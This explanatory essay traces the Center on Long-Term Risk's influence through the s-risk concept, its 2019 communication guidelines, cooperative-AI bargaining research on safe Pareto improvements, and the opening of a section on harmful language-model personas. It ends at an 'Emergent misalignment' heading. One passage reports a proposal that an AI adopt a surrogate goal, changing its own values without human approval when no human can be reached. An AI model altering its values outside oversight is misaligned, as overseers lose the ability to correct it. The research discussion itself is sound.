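# The Influence of the Center on Long-Term Risk on AI Safety and Longtermist Thought

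## What the Center on Long-Term Risk is, and how the term "s-risk" spread

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity in London that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could lead to suffering on an enormous scale. According to its *Transparency* page, it started in July 2013 as a volunteer effort with no expenses. It was called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) until 2020. For its first eight years it operated inside other organisations, chiefly the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity that promoted effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in late 2019 and put all its work on future suffering under the new name CLR in early 2020. It chose a new name because its staff found FRI's "too grandiose and confusing", as EAF explained in its plans for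 2020, and because EAF's name was too close to that of the Centre for Effective Altruism. EAF passed the operation to an independent UK charity at the end of 2021 and closed in 2025.

CLR's work draws on longtermism and suffering-focused ethics. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, largely because many more beings may live in the future than live now. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness or other goods. A person can hold either without the other. Most longtermists have worried chiefly that humanity might not survive, whereas CLR worries that civilisation, or whatever replaces it, might survive and go terribly.

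To assess CLR's influence, we have to ask which later developments would not have happened, or would have come later, without it. Shared vocabulary alone cannot settle that, since people often reach the same idea separately. But the use of a word can be traced, and CLR's best-known contribution to longtermist thought is the term "s-risk."

### What counts as an s-risk

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". This definition comes from the current version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, last edited in August 2019. "Significant" here means significant relative to the expected future suffering that present action could affect.

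A related concept is existential risk, or x-risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the clearest case. A virus that killed every human would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

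Some scenarios are both s-risks and existential risks. Suppose an AI that is indifferent to human values takes permanent control and runs vast numbers of sentient worker programs, all of them suffering, across the galaxy. Humanity has lost its potential, and the suffering is astronomical. As an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk, Althaus and Gloor describe an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. There is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so the civilisation has kept nearly all of its potential, but the unhappy beings still outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by tens of trillions to one.

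### How the term took shape

The idea is older than the organisation. Brian Tomasik wrote the first version of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), which CLR now hosts, in December 2011, a year and a half before FRI began. In it he asked whether the spread of Earth-based life or machines into space would raise or lower the total amount of suffering. He considered several possible sources of suffering: settlers carrying wild animals to other planets, scientists running simulations of sentient creatures, useful algorithms that work enough like pain to count as pain, and things nobody has thought of yet. For each source, he also looked for a way colonisation might reduce suffering, such as missions to relieve the misery of alien wildlife, but mostly found a counter-mechanism at least as strong. He estimated a probability of about 70% that human colonisation of space would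 cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness.

He also calculated how much weight to give an opposing consideration, that crueller aliens might take the space humans left empty. He scored alien colonisation at −1, colonisation under human values at −0.5, and colonisation in which human values lose control at −1. With a 50% chance of losing control, colonisation from Earth averages −0.75, so it beats staying home only if the probability that aliens would otherwise arrive is above 75%. Tomasik found so high a probability hard to defend, though he stressed that the result depended heavily on the assumptions. He also did not want to fight the people who hope to settle space. He expected resistance to fail, so he proposed accepting their expansion in return for safeguards against suffering. Nearly everything FRI published afterwards shows the same preference for bargaining.

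In 2016, Althaus and Gloor credited Tomasik in a footnote with having "essentially coined" the term. They added a contrast with "existential risk", objecting that this phrase covers both empty futures and horrific ones, and that many people used it as if it meant only extinction. They wanted longtermists to stop treating the future as a choice between extinction and utopia.

Max Daniel of FRI then took the idea to a general audience at EA Global Boston, an effective altruism conference. In *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) used a grid from Bostrom that sorts risks by scope (how many individuals an outcome affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is terminal in severity but personal in scope, and extinction is worse in scope. Daniel placed s-risks at the worst end of both scales and defined them as risks of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", in an amount "vastly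 exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". He also introduced them as a subclass of existential risks, which is hard to reconcile with the 10²⁵ example. In a passage updated in June 2019, he allowed that some s-risks may fall outside that class if one thinks humanity's full potential could include a universe three-quarters happy and one-quarter miserable.

Daniel also addressed the objection that nobody would want such an outcome. He agreed that deliberate cruelty was improbable but argued that such outcomes mostly don't require it. The first sentient AIs might be unable to tell anyone that they suffer. A machine with some arbitrary goal might run suffering simulations because they are useful to it. Or agents who all dislike suffering might still cause it during a conflict, a route that later became CLR's main subject.

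The academic version, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017), appeared the same year in the journal *Informatica*. It kept Daniel's threshold almost word for word, with "astronomical" in place of "cosmic", and divided the concept into three types of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of a huge population suffers so badly at some point that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives are the majority among everyone who will ever live. The distinction matters because moral views differ on which of these outcomes are acceptable. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept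 an astronomical suffering outcome if it came with a much larger amount of happiness, but would never accept a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

The definition then changed again. A catalogue entry for Althaus and Gloor (2019), *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, apparently has the older abstract, with "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the current text has "cosmically significant amounts". FRI's staff had been working on a definition that would cover only the scenarios with the highest expected badness, much as "existential risk" covers drastic losses but not small dips. It is unclear whether the August 2019 edit was that new definition or a step towards it, because in September the staff still described the work as unfinished.

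The change replaces a fixed threshold (suffering in Earth's history) with a relative one (expected future suffering). In a very large future, even a tiny rate of misery exceeds the old threshold, but it may not meet the new one. If one already expects 10³⁰ unhappy beings, for example, another 10²⁵ would add only 0.001%. So the essay's example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk fits the older definition better than the current one.

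### The 2019 communication guidelines

According to EAF, longtermists who worried about s-risks and those who worried about extinction had worked together very little until 2018. To change that, EAF worked with Nick Beckstead to produce two companion documents on how each camp should write about the future. Beckstead was then a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of longtermist work.

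In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) addressed the suffering-focused camp. They feared that a reader might conclude that human extinction would be good and act on it. They thought the danger came from combining three beliefs. The first is that the future will contain more bad than good, the second that one should maximise expected value as one judges it oneself, even against common-sense morality and everyone else's views, and the third that one should take one's explicit beliefs literally and act on them. The third is a core idea of effective altruism, and they did not want to discourage it in general. They already argued against acting unilaterally, as the second belief recommends, but expected some people to do so regardless. They therefore asked writers to advocate pessimism about the future less.

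This meant writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks, preferably "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Writers who insisted on discussing the fundamental questions were to go beyond academic norms in presenting the other side, promote compromise, and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. Vollmer and colleagues openly said that their own camp stood to gain trust, advice from senior AI researchers, and better access to talent and large donors.

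In return, Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asked the larger camp to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain tragedy, and to flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers would dispute, such as that future lives will be good on average. He also asked writers to mention ideas for reducing astronomical harms when the audience was receptive, and put that request in bold because it mattered most to EAF. He passed on a reading list from EAF that included Althaus and Gloor's essay, Daniel's talk, and Sotala and Gloor's paper. Endorsers of his document included the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bostrom, and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Under both documents, honesty takes priority where it conflicts with cooperation.

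EAF had planned to review the arrangement at the end of 2020, but the review was delayed. After talks with Open Philanthropy's staff, CLR extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher, saw the documents privately in July 2019 and asked FRI to take him off its website. In an essay published that October, Knutsson (2019) objected that a funder and its grantee were coordinating out of public view on which moral ideas people should write about. Also in July 2019, Open Philanthropy had awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators. Beckstead had defended the view that the future's expected value is astronomically great, and EAF's document suggested citing his dissertation. Among other cases from his own experience, Knutsson reported that Stefan Torges of EAF had asked whether he had considered changing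 the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, a paper already accepted by a journal. The paper challenges moral views of the kind Beckstead held. Knutsson asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its grant page, and Torges, according to Knutsson, replied that he could not share further information.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection, that the trade was lopsided. The reader argued that anyone who values happiness and suffering equally already has reason to dislike s-risks, so mentioning them requires no concession, while suffering-focused writers had to supply arguments against their own ethics. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) replied that both documents recommended mentioning moral uncertainty, that balanced writing persuades better, and that most of the feedback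 it had sought was favourable. The reader partly accepted this. In the same review of 2019, EAF conceded that it had not sought feedback systematically enough and should have published the guidelines sooner. It released them that December.

Knutsson was largely right about secrecy, and EAF more or less said so. His charge about money is harder to judge. He inferred from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines, but this doesn't show that the grant was conditional on them. Still, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example.

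### Where the word went

Some of the early uptake came from outsiders giving FRI's people a platform. A typical example is the Future of Life Institute's June 2018 podcast episode, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, in which an independent host interviewed an FRI associate. In 2020, CLR spread its research mainly through a series of talks to seven organisations, including OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to its annual review (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

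The term is now common on the movement's websites, though usually in its 2017 sense, and CLR's later redefinition seems not to have spread. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* compares s-risks with all past suffering on Earth and counts them as existential risks. The EA Forum's *S-risk* entry also places the topic under existential risk.

80,000 Hours is the most useful test of how far the term spread, because its website shows both which terms it uses and how it ranks problems. Its profile *'S-risks'*, published in September 2022, gives the problem the rating "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. The profile estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) lists s-risks among "emerging priorities", which it describes as more speculative but possibly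 critical as AI develops. S-risks were still in that group in November 2026, alongside the moral status of digital minds and space governance. The 80,000 Hours topic archive has 11 items tagged for s-risks, nine of them podcast episodes, compared with 142 for existential risk. Two of the nine episodes are interviews with MacAskill, and none has the term in its title.

Books and academic philosophy offer less evidence of the term's spread. Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) is a book on s-risks, and his introduction for the Center for Reducing Suffering urges people who want to help others effectively to consider them a top priority. But Baumann has sat on CLR's board, so his work is hardly independent uptake. Much the same is true of Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), a journal article that weighs suffering on an astronomical scale against extinction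 and the loss of future value. A clearer example of outside uptake is Émile Torres's 2018 article on space colonisation in the journal *Futures*, which has "suffering risks" in its title.

Other writers have covered parts of the same subject in their own terms. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a category of "unrecoverable dystopia", and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares the best possible future with an "anti-eutopia". Bostrom wrote of "mindcrime", harm done to sentient minds inside a computer, and of "hyper-existential catastrophe". His 2013 chart of risks had a column for "hellish" severity, as Sotala and Gloor noticed, but he placed no concrete outcome in it.

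The idea that some futures are worse than extinction would very probably have existed without CLR, since Tomasik had written about it at length before FRI existed and Bostrom had allowed for it. FRI supplied a short name, a definition, and a handful of introductory texts that 80,000 Hours and Beckstead could put on reading lists. Without those, longtermists might have kept discussing the subject in scattered pieces under several names.

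CLR has been ambivalent about publicity. By early 2022 it thought that drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful, so it kept much of its research unpublished. On its *Research* page, CLR now describes its goal as addressing "worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI".

### Whether s-risks deserve priority

The term "s-risk" spread much further than the view that preventing s-risks should be a priority, partly because the concept is easy to accept. Nearly everybody agrees that astronomical suffering would be terrible, but agreeing with that doesn't commit anyone to working on preventing it before working on extinction. In 2017, Daniel set out the argument that we should prevent the worst risks, that s-risks are the worst risks, and that we should therefore prevent s-risks. He rejected it because probability, tractability and neglect matter as well as badness.

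One objection is that the priority depends on a contested ethics. Althaus and Gloor in effect concede much of this when they compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. They say buying is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds one's "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness one thinks is needed to outweigh a unit of suffering. Someone who expects a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering should buy tickets if they think ten units are enough to outweigh one of suffering, but should try to improve the possible futures instead if they think it takes a thousand. Some prominent effective altruists had privately put the expected ratio at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor thought that far too high, but agreed that the ratio was above one and plausibly well above. In EAF's guidelines, Vollmer and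 colleagues went further, writing that most researchers in the suffering-focused camp expect the long-term future to be very positive, so the best case for their priority rests on "fairly strong normative assumptions or neglectedness considerations".

CLR responds that people with many different moral views have reason to prevent s-risks, and Sotala and Gloor worked through these views. People who hold rights-based theories would object to minds suffering with no means of escape. Prioritarians, who give more weight to helping whoever is worst off, also have a clear reason to prevent s-risks, as do people who care more about making existing people happy than about creating new happy people. Even a classical utilitarian wants less suffering if nothing else changes. Someone unsure which view is right might imagine the views as parties in a parliament, where reducing suffering would win many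 votes. These arguments support devoting some resources to s-risks, but they don't settle what to do when an action lowers one risk and raises the other. Sotala and Gloor accept that the views diverge in such cases, and they advise looking for measures that avoid the trade-off.

Neglect is a better argument for people outside suffering-focused ethics. If only a few dozen people work on a problem, one more may achieve a lot. But that holds only if the newcomer has something useful to do, and 80,000 Hours says it knows of fewer high-impact openings here than on its top problems.

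The other main objection is that such outcomes are too unlikely. People and other agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, which should create strong pressure against the worst futures. Althaus and Gloor reply that many different scenarios could lead to such outcomes, so the chance that at least one happens may be fairly high even if each is improbable. Psychologists have found that people underestimate this kind of combined probability. Daniel adds that the argument is not a Pascal's wager, in which a vast stake makes up for a negligible probability, because it relies on technologies that AI safety researchers already take seriously. He put s-risks at "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI.

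The disjunctive argument has a gap, partly acknowledged in a footnote, because many of the processes that could accidentally produce suffering could also accidentally produce pleasure. The first reply is that the risks still outweigh the benefits for anyone who gives suffering at least some priority, but this relies on the contested ethics. The second reply avoids that problem by suggesting that people value complicated things, so an indifferent process is more likely to produce misery than anything worth having. That may be true, but it applies to accidents and has little bearing on a future that people shape deliberately.

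Much of the disagreement depends on which definition of s-risk people use. If an s-risk is any future with vastly more suffering than Earth has known, 80,000 Hours accepts that one is quite likely, because the future may hold so many individuals. But many of those futures would be very good on balance, and few people would prioritize preventing them over preventing extinction. If an s-risk must be worse than extinction, the moral case is much less controversial, but the probability is lower. 80,000 Hours guesses that it is very low, much lower than that of extinction, but says it is hard to know because so few people have studied the question. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the leading hypothesis is that s-risks would come from agents who have advanced technology and are willing to cause massive suffering to achieve their goals, but research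 began so recently that other likely sources may yet be found.

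## From CLR's work on conflict and bargaining to cooperative AI research

AI systems that threaten one another could cause suffering by carrying out their threats, even if none of them has suffering as a goal. CLR has worked on this risk since *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a research agenda for preventing it. "Transformative" means powerful enough to change the long-run course of civilisation. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which CLR was then part of, announced the agenda under its own name. Jesse Clifton, who later directed CLR, drew on international relations, game theory, machine learning and several other fields to look for technical and political ways to prevent conflict between such systems.

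### Why capable agents might fail to agree

Fighting destroys things, so two agents who foresee a fight can usually find a deal that both would prefer to fighting. A bargaining failure is an outcome, such as a war or a carried-out threat, that everyone involved likes less than some agreement they could have reached. There are at least four reasons to doubt that sufficiently intelligent agents would always find such an agreement.

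Private information is one reason bargaining fails. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does, and a weak side has a reason to pretend to be strong. An opponent who cannot tell a bluff from a real threat will sometimes defy a real one. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) cites a machine-learning example from 2017, in which a negotiating agent trained by trial and error reached agreement with people less often than a model that imitated human negotiators. Better ways of proving private facts would help, and computers may be good at that.

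Even if both sides shared every fact, they would still face the problem of commitment. Suppose one state expects to grow stronger than its neighbour. It can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise, so the neighbour may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. According to a reply to a reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation's online version of the agenda, this can happen even when both sides know everything relevant and can divide the stakes however they like.

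Agents may also start from different assumptions, or priors, about how the world works. Two agents might want the same prize, worth 100, and each believe it has a 70% chance of winning a fight for it. If each would lose 10 in the fight whether or not it won, each expects to gain 60 by fighting, and no division of the prize gives both of them that much. Revealing hidden facts might end the disagreement if those facts caused it, but agents with different priors could see the same evidence and still disagree.

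Finally, they may have different ideas of a fair deal, even when both sincerely want one.

The ability to make binding commitments would solve some of these problems and worsen others. In CLR's current *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before learning that the two are incompatible. Each could promise to back down in that case, but an opponent who knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding more. So each has some reason to make the commitment unconditional.

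Threats connect conflict with suffering. A threat works only if the target badly wants to avoid the threatened outcome, so even an agent that is otherwise indifferent to suffering has reason to threaten it when the target cares about preventing it. The agent has to carry out the threat only if it fails and the agent has bound itself in advance. With very advanced technology, the resulting harm could be on the scale of an s-risk. This argument explains how such harm could come about, but not how likely it is. It requires several agents powerful enough to threaten one another, credible commitments, a target that can be influenced by threats of suffering, and a breakdown in bargaining.

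### Clashing ideas of fairness

The fairness problem is the easiest of the four to study in existing systems. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested it with small learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They had noticed that researchers mostly tested cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In a bargaining problem there are several, and the players prefer different ones.

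Their simplest example is a version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to attend the same concert but have different tastes. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. A utilitarian, who maximises the total payoff, picks Bach (5 against 4). An egalitarian, who maximises the lower payoff, picks Stravinsky (2 against 1). The Nash rule, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, selects a coin toss, since the expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, against 4 for either concert. All three rules are impartial, but two agents following different rules may end up at different concerts.

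Stastny and colleagues used four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single cooperative solution. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. The others were a repeated version of the concert game and a new, asymmetric Coin Game, in which two players can collect a "Cooperation coin" by standing on it together, but one benefits more than the other. A pair that cared about fairness would therefore sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a "Disagreement coin" alone.

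They trained agents with two algorithms. An agent using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) takes account of how its behaviour will change what its opponent learns. It has no explicit standard of fairness, though it may learn to act as if it had one. An agent using approximate Markov tit-for-tat is given an explicit standard, a "welfare function" chosen by the experimenter. It learns one policy that maximises this function and another that punishes, and it switches to punishment when it infers that the other player has defected. For some of these agents the welfare function was the total reward, and for others it was the total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

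The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately, as two companies might deploy systems that had never interacted. They scored each pair from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best result under one of the welfare functions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, the pairs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different welfare functions generally did much worse.

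These scores measure how well the pairs did, not how often they failed, and the tit-for-tat results for the asymmetric Coin Game are uneven. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. With a utilitarian in the first role and an inequality-averse agent in the second, the score fell to 0.12. With the roles reversed, it was 0.92. A likely explanation is that a utilitarian agent in the first role mistakes its partner's taking the extra coins for cheating and punishes it, whereas in the reversed roles the utilitarian is entitled to the extra coins but doesn't take them. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing partners who were only following another impartial standard.

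Their remedy was an agent that accepts several standards. When it notices that its partner is following a different one, it picks again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. The 0.12 rose to 0.69 with such an agent in the second role and to 0.91 with one in the first role. But a partner that accepts only one standard can exploit this flexibility, because an agent that accepts either always ends up following the partner's preferred one. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave the flexibility to others.

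The experiment shows that algorithms designed for cooperation can fail for this reason, but it provides little evidence of how often modern AI systems would do so. The agents were small, could not discuss their disagreement and, in most cases, needed full knowledge of each other's rewards. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including runs in which a utilitarian agent had learned the egalitarian outcome.

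### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that cannot agree on what is fair might still agree to make disagreement less destructive. This is the idea behind Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would originally have bargained.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a delegate whose judgement it trusts more than its own. By default, each delegate can send an army to claim the desert, or raise an army but keep it at home. If both claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. A delegate could also send only a political leader, but an unarmed country is at the mercy of an armed one, so no sensible delegate would do this.

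The parliaments can do better by jointly changing the delegates' instructions, so that the delegates consider only the unarmed options and treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The delegates' problem has the same structure as before, but whenever they would have gone to war, two leaders argue in a desert instead. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching instruction, since otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

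The proof that this is safe relies on two assumptions about the delegates, neither of which requires anyone to predict who will back down. The first is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated option, meaning one that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the options and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one game into the other.

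In an example with invented figures, two delegates bargain, and if they fail to agree, a conflict follows in which each side loses 10. Their principals, the parties they represent, arrange to replace the conflict with a harmless substitute worth 0. The delegates bargain exactly as before.

| Result | Probability | Payoffs with real conflict | Payoffs with substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even deal | 0.4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
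| Deal favouring the first side | 0.2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| Deal favouring the second side | 0.2 | 2, 8 | 2, 8 |
| No deal | 0.2 | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |

With real conflict, each side expects 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. With the substitute, the last term disappears and each expects 4. The change is safe whatever the probabilities are, because every deal is worth the same as before and failing to reach a deal is less bad for both sides than before. If the chance of no deal is *p*, each side gains 10*p*, which is never negative.

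The guarantee no longer holds if the delegates bargain differently because of the substitute. They might reason that failure now does little harm and hold out for more. If the chance of no deal rises to *q* and the three kinds of deal keep their relative probabilities, each side expects 5(1 − *q*), which is less than the original 2 once *q* exceeds 0.6. One side can also lose while the other gains. If only the first delegate becomes more stubborn, and the pair reach (8, 2) with probability 0.7 and no deal with probability 0.3, the first side expects 5.6 and the second expects 1.4, which is less than the original 2, so the second principal should have refused the arrangement.

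So the delegates must keep treating the substitute as though they lost 10 from it. One way to arrange this is to use a surrogate goal. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something new and harmless than about the original goal, so that others threaten the harmless thing instead. Another way is to simulate a war and honour the result.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, partly avoid the need for such pretence. The players commit to take certain real actions depending on the result of a "token game", whose moves mean nothing in themselves, and then play it. In one example based on the game of Chicken, these commitments, which include payments between the players, move every payoff halfway towards 5, so each player's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −2. The gaps between the payoffs all shrink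 in proportion, so the players have the same reasons to be stubborn or yield as before. In my illustration, a substitute worth 0 would change those proportions. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made SPIs substantially more common.

### Whether capable agents need the help

Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed AI safety organisations for donors, asked why principals competent enough to arrange an SPI would need delegates at all. Part of the answer is that agreeing on a less harmful form of conflict can be easier than agreeing on who should get what. In Chicken, if each player expects the other to swerve, no single settlement looks good to both, but both would still prefer a crash to be less deadly. The objection still has some force, because the principals must be able to enforce each other's instructions and must understand the game well enough to find a harmless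 substitute, which Oesterheld and Conitzer proved to be computationally hard in general. SPIs seem more natural where delegation would happen anyway, as when a company deploys an AI negotiator or an AI builds its successor.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that capable agents would need people to do the game theory for them. One reply draws on *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Nicolas Macé and colleagues, which argues that even arbitrarily capable agents could make incompatible demands because there may be no single rational way to bargain. This explains why conflict might persist, but not why the agents would overlook a safe Pareto improvement.

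CLR answered this more directly in its new agenda in April 2026. DiGiovanni agrees there that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but worries that hasty commitments by earlier AIs or their developers may rule them out. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached.

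Timing also affects the bargaining itself, because an agent that expects an SPI to protect it may set higher demands from the start. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not its opponent joins the SPI, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the opponent would refuse. CLR has not settled whether opponents would insist on ruling out such increases. If they would, an AI may need to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment, and it could be too late to fix the problem afterwards.

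Even without that complication, an arrangement that benefits everyone may fail because each agent fears what the others will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied agents that submit programs able to read one another. Each program makes its usual demand and, if bargaining fails, proposes a less harmful outcome. They proved that under certain conditions every agent would individually choose such a program, and that none would end up worse off than if it had given in. These conditions are demanding, since the agents must commit simultaneously, be able to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, and not expect those who refuse the SPI to punish those who accept it. The 2026 agenda lists these assumptions as ones to relax or understand better.

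CLR's answer to Mowshowitz therefore justifies a narrower programme than the theory alone might suggest. The most urgent task is to stop people and early AIs from closing off options, while much of the remaining theory can wait until AIs are better at research. CLR plans to give some of that work to AIs, though in April it found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. A commenter on CLR's agenda asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs would help, and DiGiovanni agreed that these were important.

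According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), CLR has also begun testing AI models, and its first brief report covered their willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The planned tests also check whether a model suggests an SPI when one is clearly advisable, and whether it looks into alternatives before making a high-stakes decision. CLR wants to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. It expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of bargaining prompts, and does not know how well results from current models will apply to later ones. CLR says that "very limited capacity" is slowing the work.

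### How much of cooperative AI came from CLR

Cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems and their users can reach and keep mutually beneficial arrangements, has origins outside CLR. In December 2020, Allan Dafoe and seven co-authors published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which called on AI researchers to make cooperation an explicit subject of study. Clifton's agenda came out almost a year earlier, but that doesn't show that it led to the paper. In its summary of the paper, GovAI, the governance institute that Dafoe founded, credits it with inspiring the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports the field.

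Many of the ideas are older still. John Nash published a theory of bargaining in 1950, Thomas Schelling wrote about bargaining and threats later that decade, and computer scientists were studying deals between rational machines by 1988. Other researchers had also trained learning agents to cooperate before CLR did, and Stastny and colleagues adapted algorithms and a game from that earlier work. Cooperative AI research would very probably exist without CLR, though it might focus less on threats and incompatible commitments.

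CLR has the strongest claim to SPIs. Oesterheld apparently began working on them at FRI, and CLR credits Tobias Baumann with introducing surrogate goals before the formal theory existed. The US National Science Foundation also sponsored the work, according to the catalogue entry for the conference version, *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2021). Few outsiders have taken up the idea. Every earlier study of SPIs that Sauerberg and Oesterheld list has Oesterheld or a CLR researcher as an author. Without CLR, the theory would probably have come later, if at all, but it has had little influence on the rest of the field so far.

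The links through people are broader and easy to document. Stastny did part of the fairness research as a CLR intern, and CLR helped fund another co-author, Johannes Treutlein. Dafoe, then at DeepMind, was also a co-author, so CLR was working directly with a founder of the field within a year of his paper. In 2026, Nathaniel Sauerberg was mentoring a CLR summer fellow on SPIs. Clifton's agenda has also reached students. BlueDot Narrated's series of readings from BlueDot's courses includes *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a recording of the agenda's opening sections.

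Funding may have mattered more than either. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker that CLR advised, funded both the Cooperative AI Foundation and Conitzer's laboratory, where Oesterheld works. These grants could support many researchers who had never dealt with CLR. How much credit CLR deserves depends on whether its advice changed the funder's decisions, and a funder with similar concerns might have found Dafoe and Conitzer without CLR's advice. The grants still count as evidence of CLR's influence, but weaker evidence than a paper its own staff wrote.

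By 2025 the different groups were writing together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, has more than forty authors. Clifton, who had stepped down as CLR's director the month before, is listed third. The list also includes Oesterheld and Conitzer, as well as Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, three of Dafoe's co-authors from 2020. Clifton's place near the top suggests a substantial contribution, but the author list cannot show which of the report's ideas came from CLR.

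## CLR's experiments on harmful personas in language models

Safe Pareto improvements address suffering that AIs might cause as a by-product of conflict, but an AI might also want others to suffer. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann discussed the human version of this problem in a 2020 EA Forum post, arguing that sadistic or psychopathic people who gain great power, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, endanger the long-term future. They called for tests of such traits that are hard to cheat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* extends the argument to AI. If cruel or spiteful people in power can cause great suffering, a powerful AI with similar dispositions might bring about something much worse than the loss of everything valuable.

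CLR approaches this danger by studying personas, the sets of correlated traits that a language model displays across many situations. A model learns from human writing which traits tend to go together, so training that reinforces one trait of a nasty character may bring out the others. Developers can train a model in only a limited range of situations, and its persona may shape how it behaves in the rest.

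CLR also had a strategic reason to study personas. According to its *2025 Plans*, published that February, CLR wanted to be known by the end of the year as a leader in one area of research relevant to s-risks. It expected many technical ways of reducing s-risks to depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers, and it wanted to build relationships with them. Personas were one of three areas it was considering, along with how AI agents behave in long interactions with one another and how AI could help with strategy research.

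### Emergent misalignment

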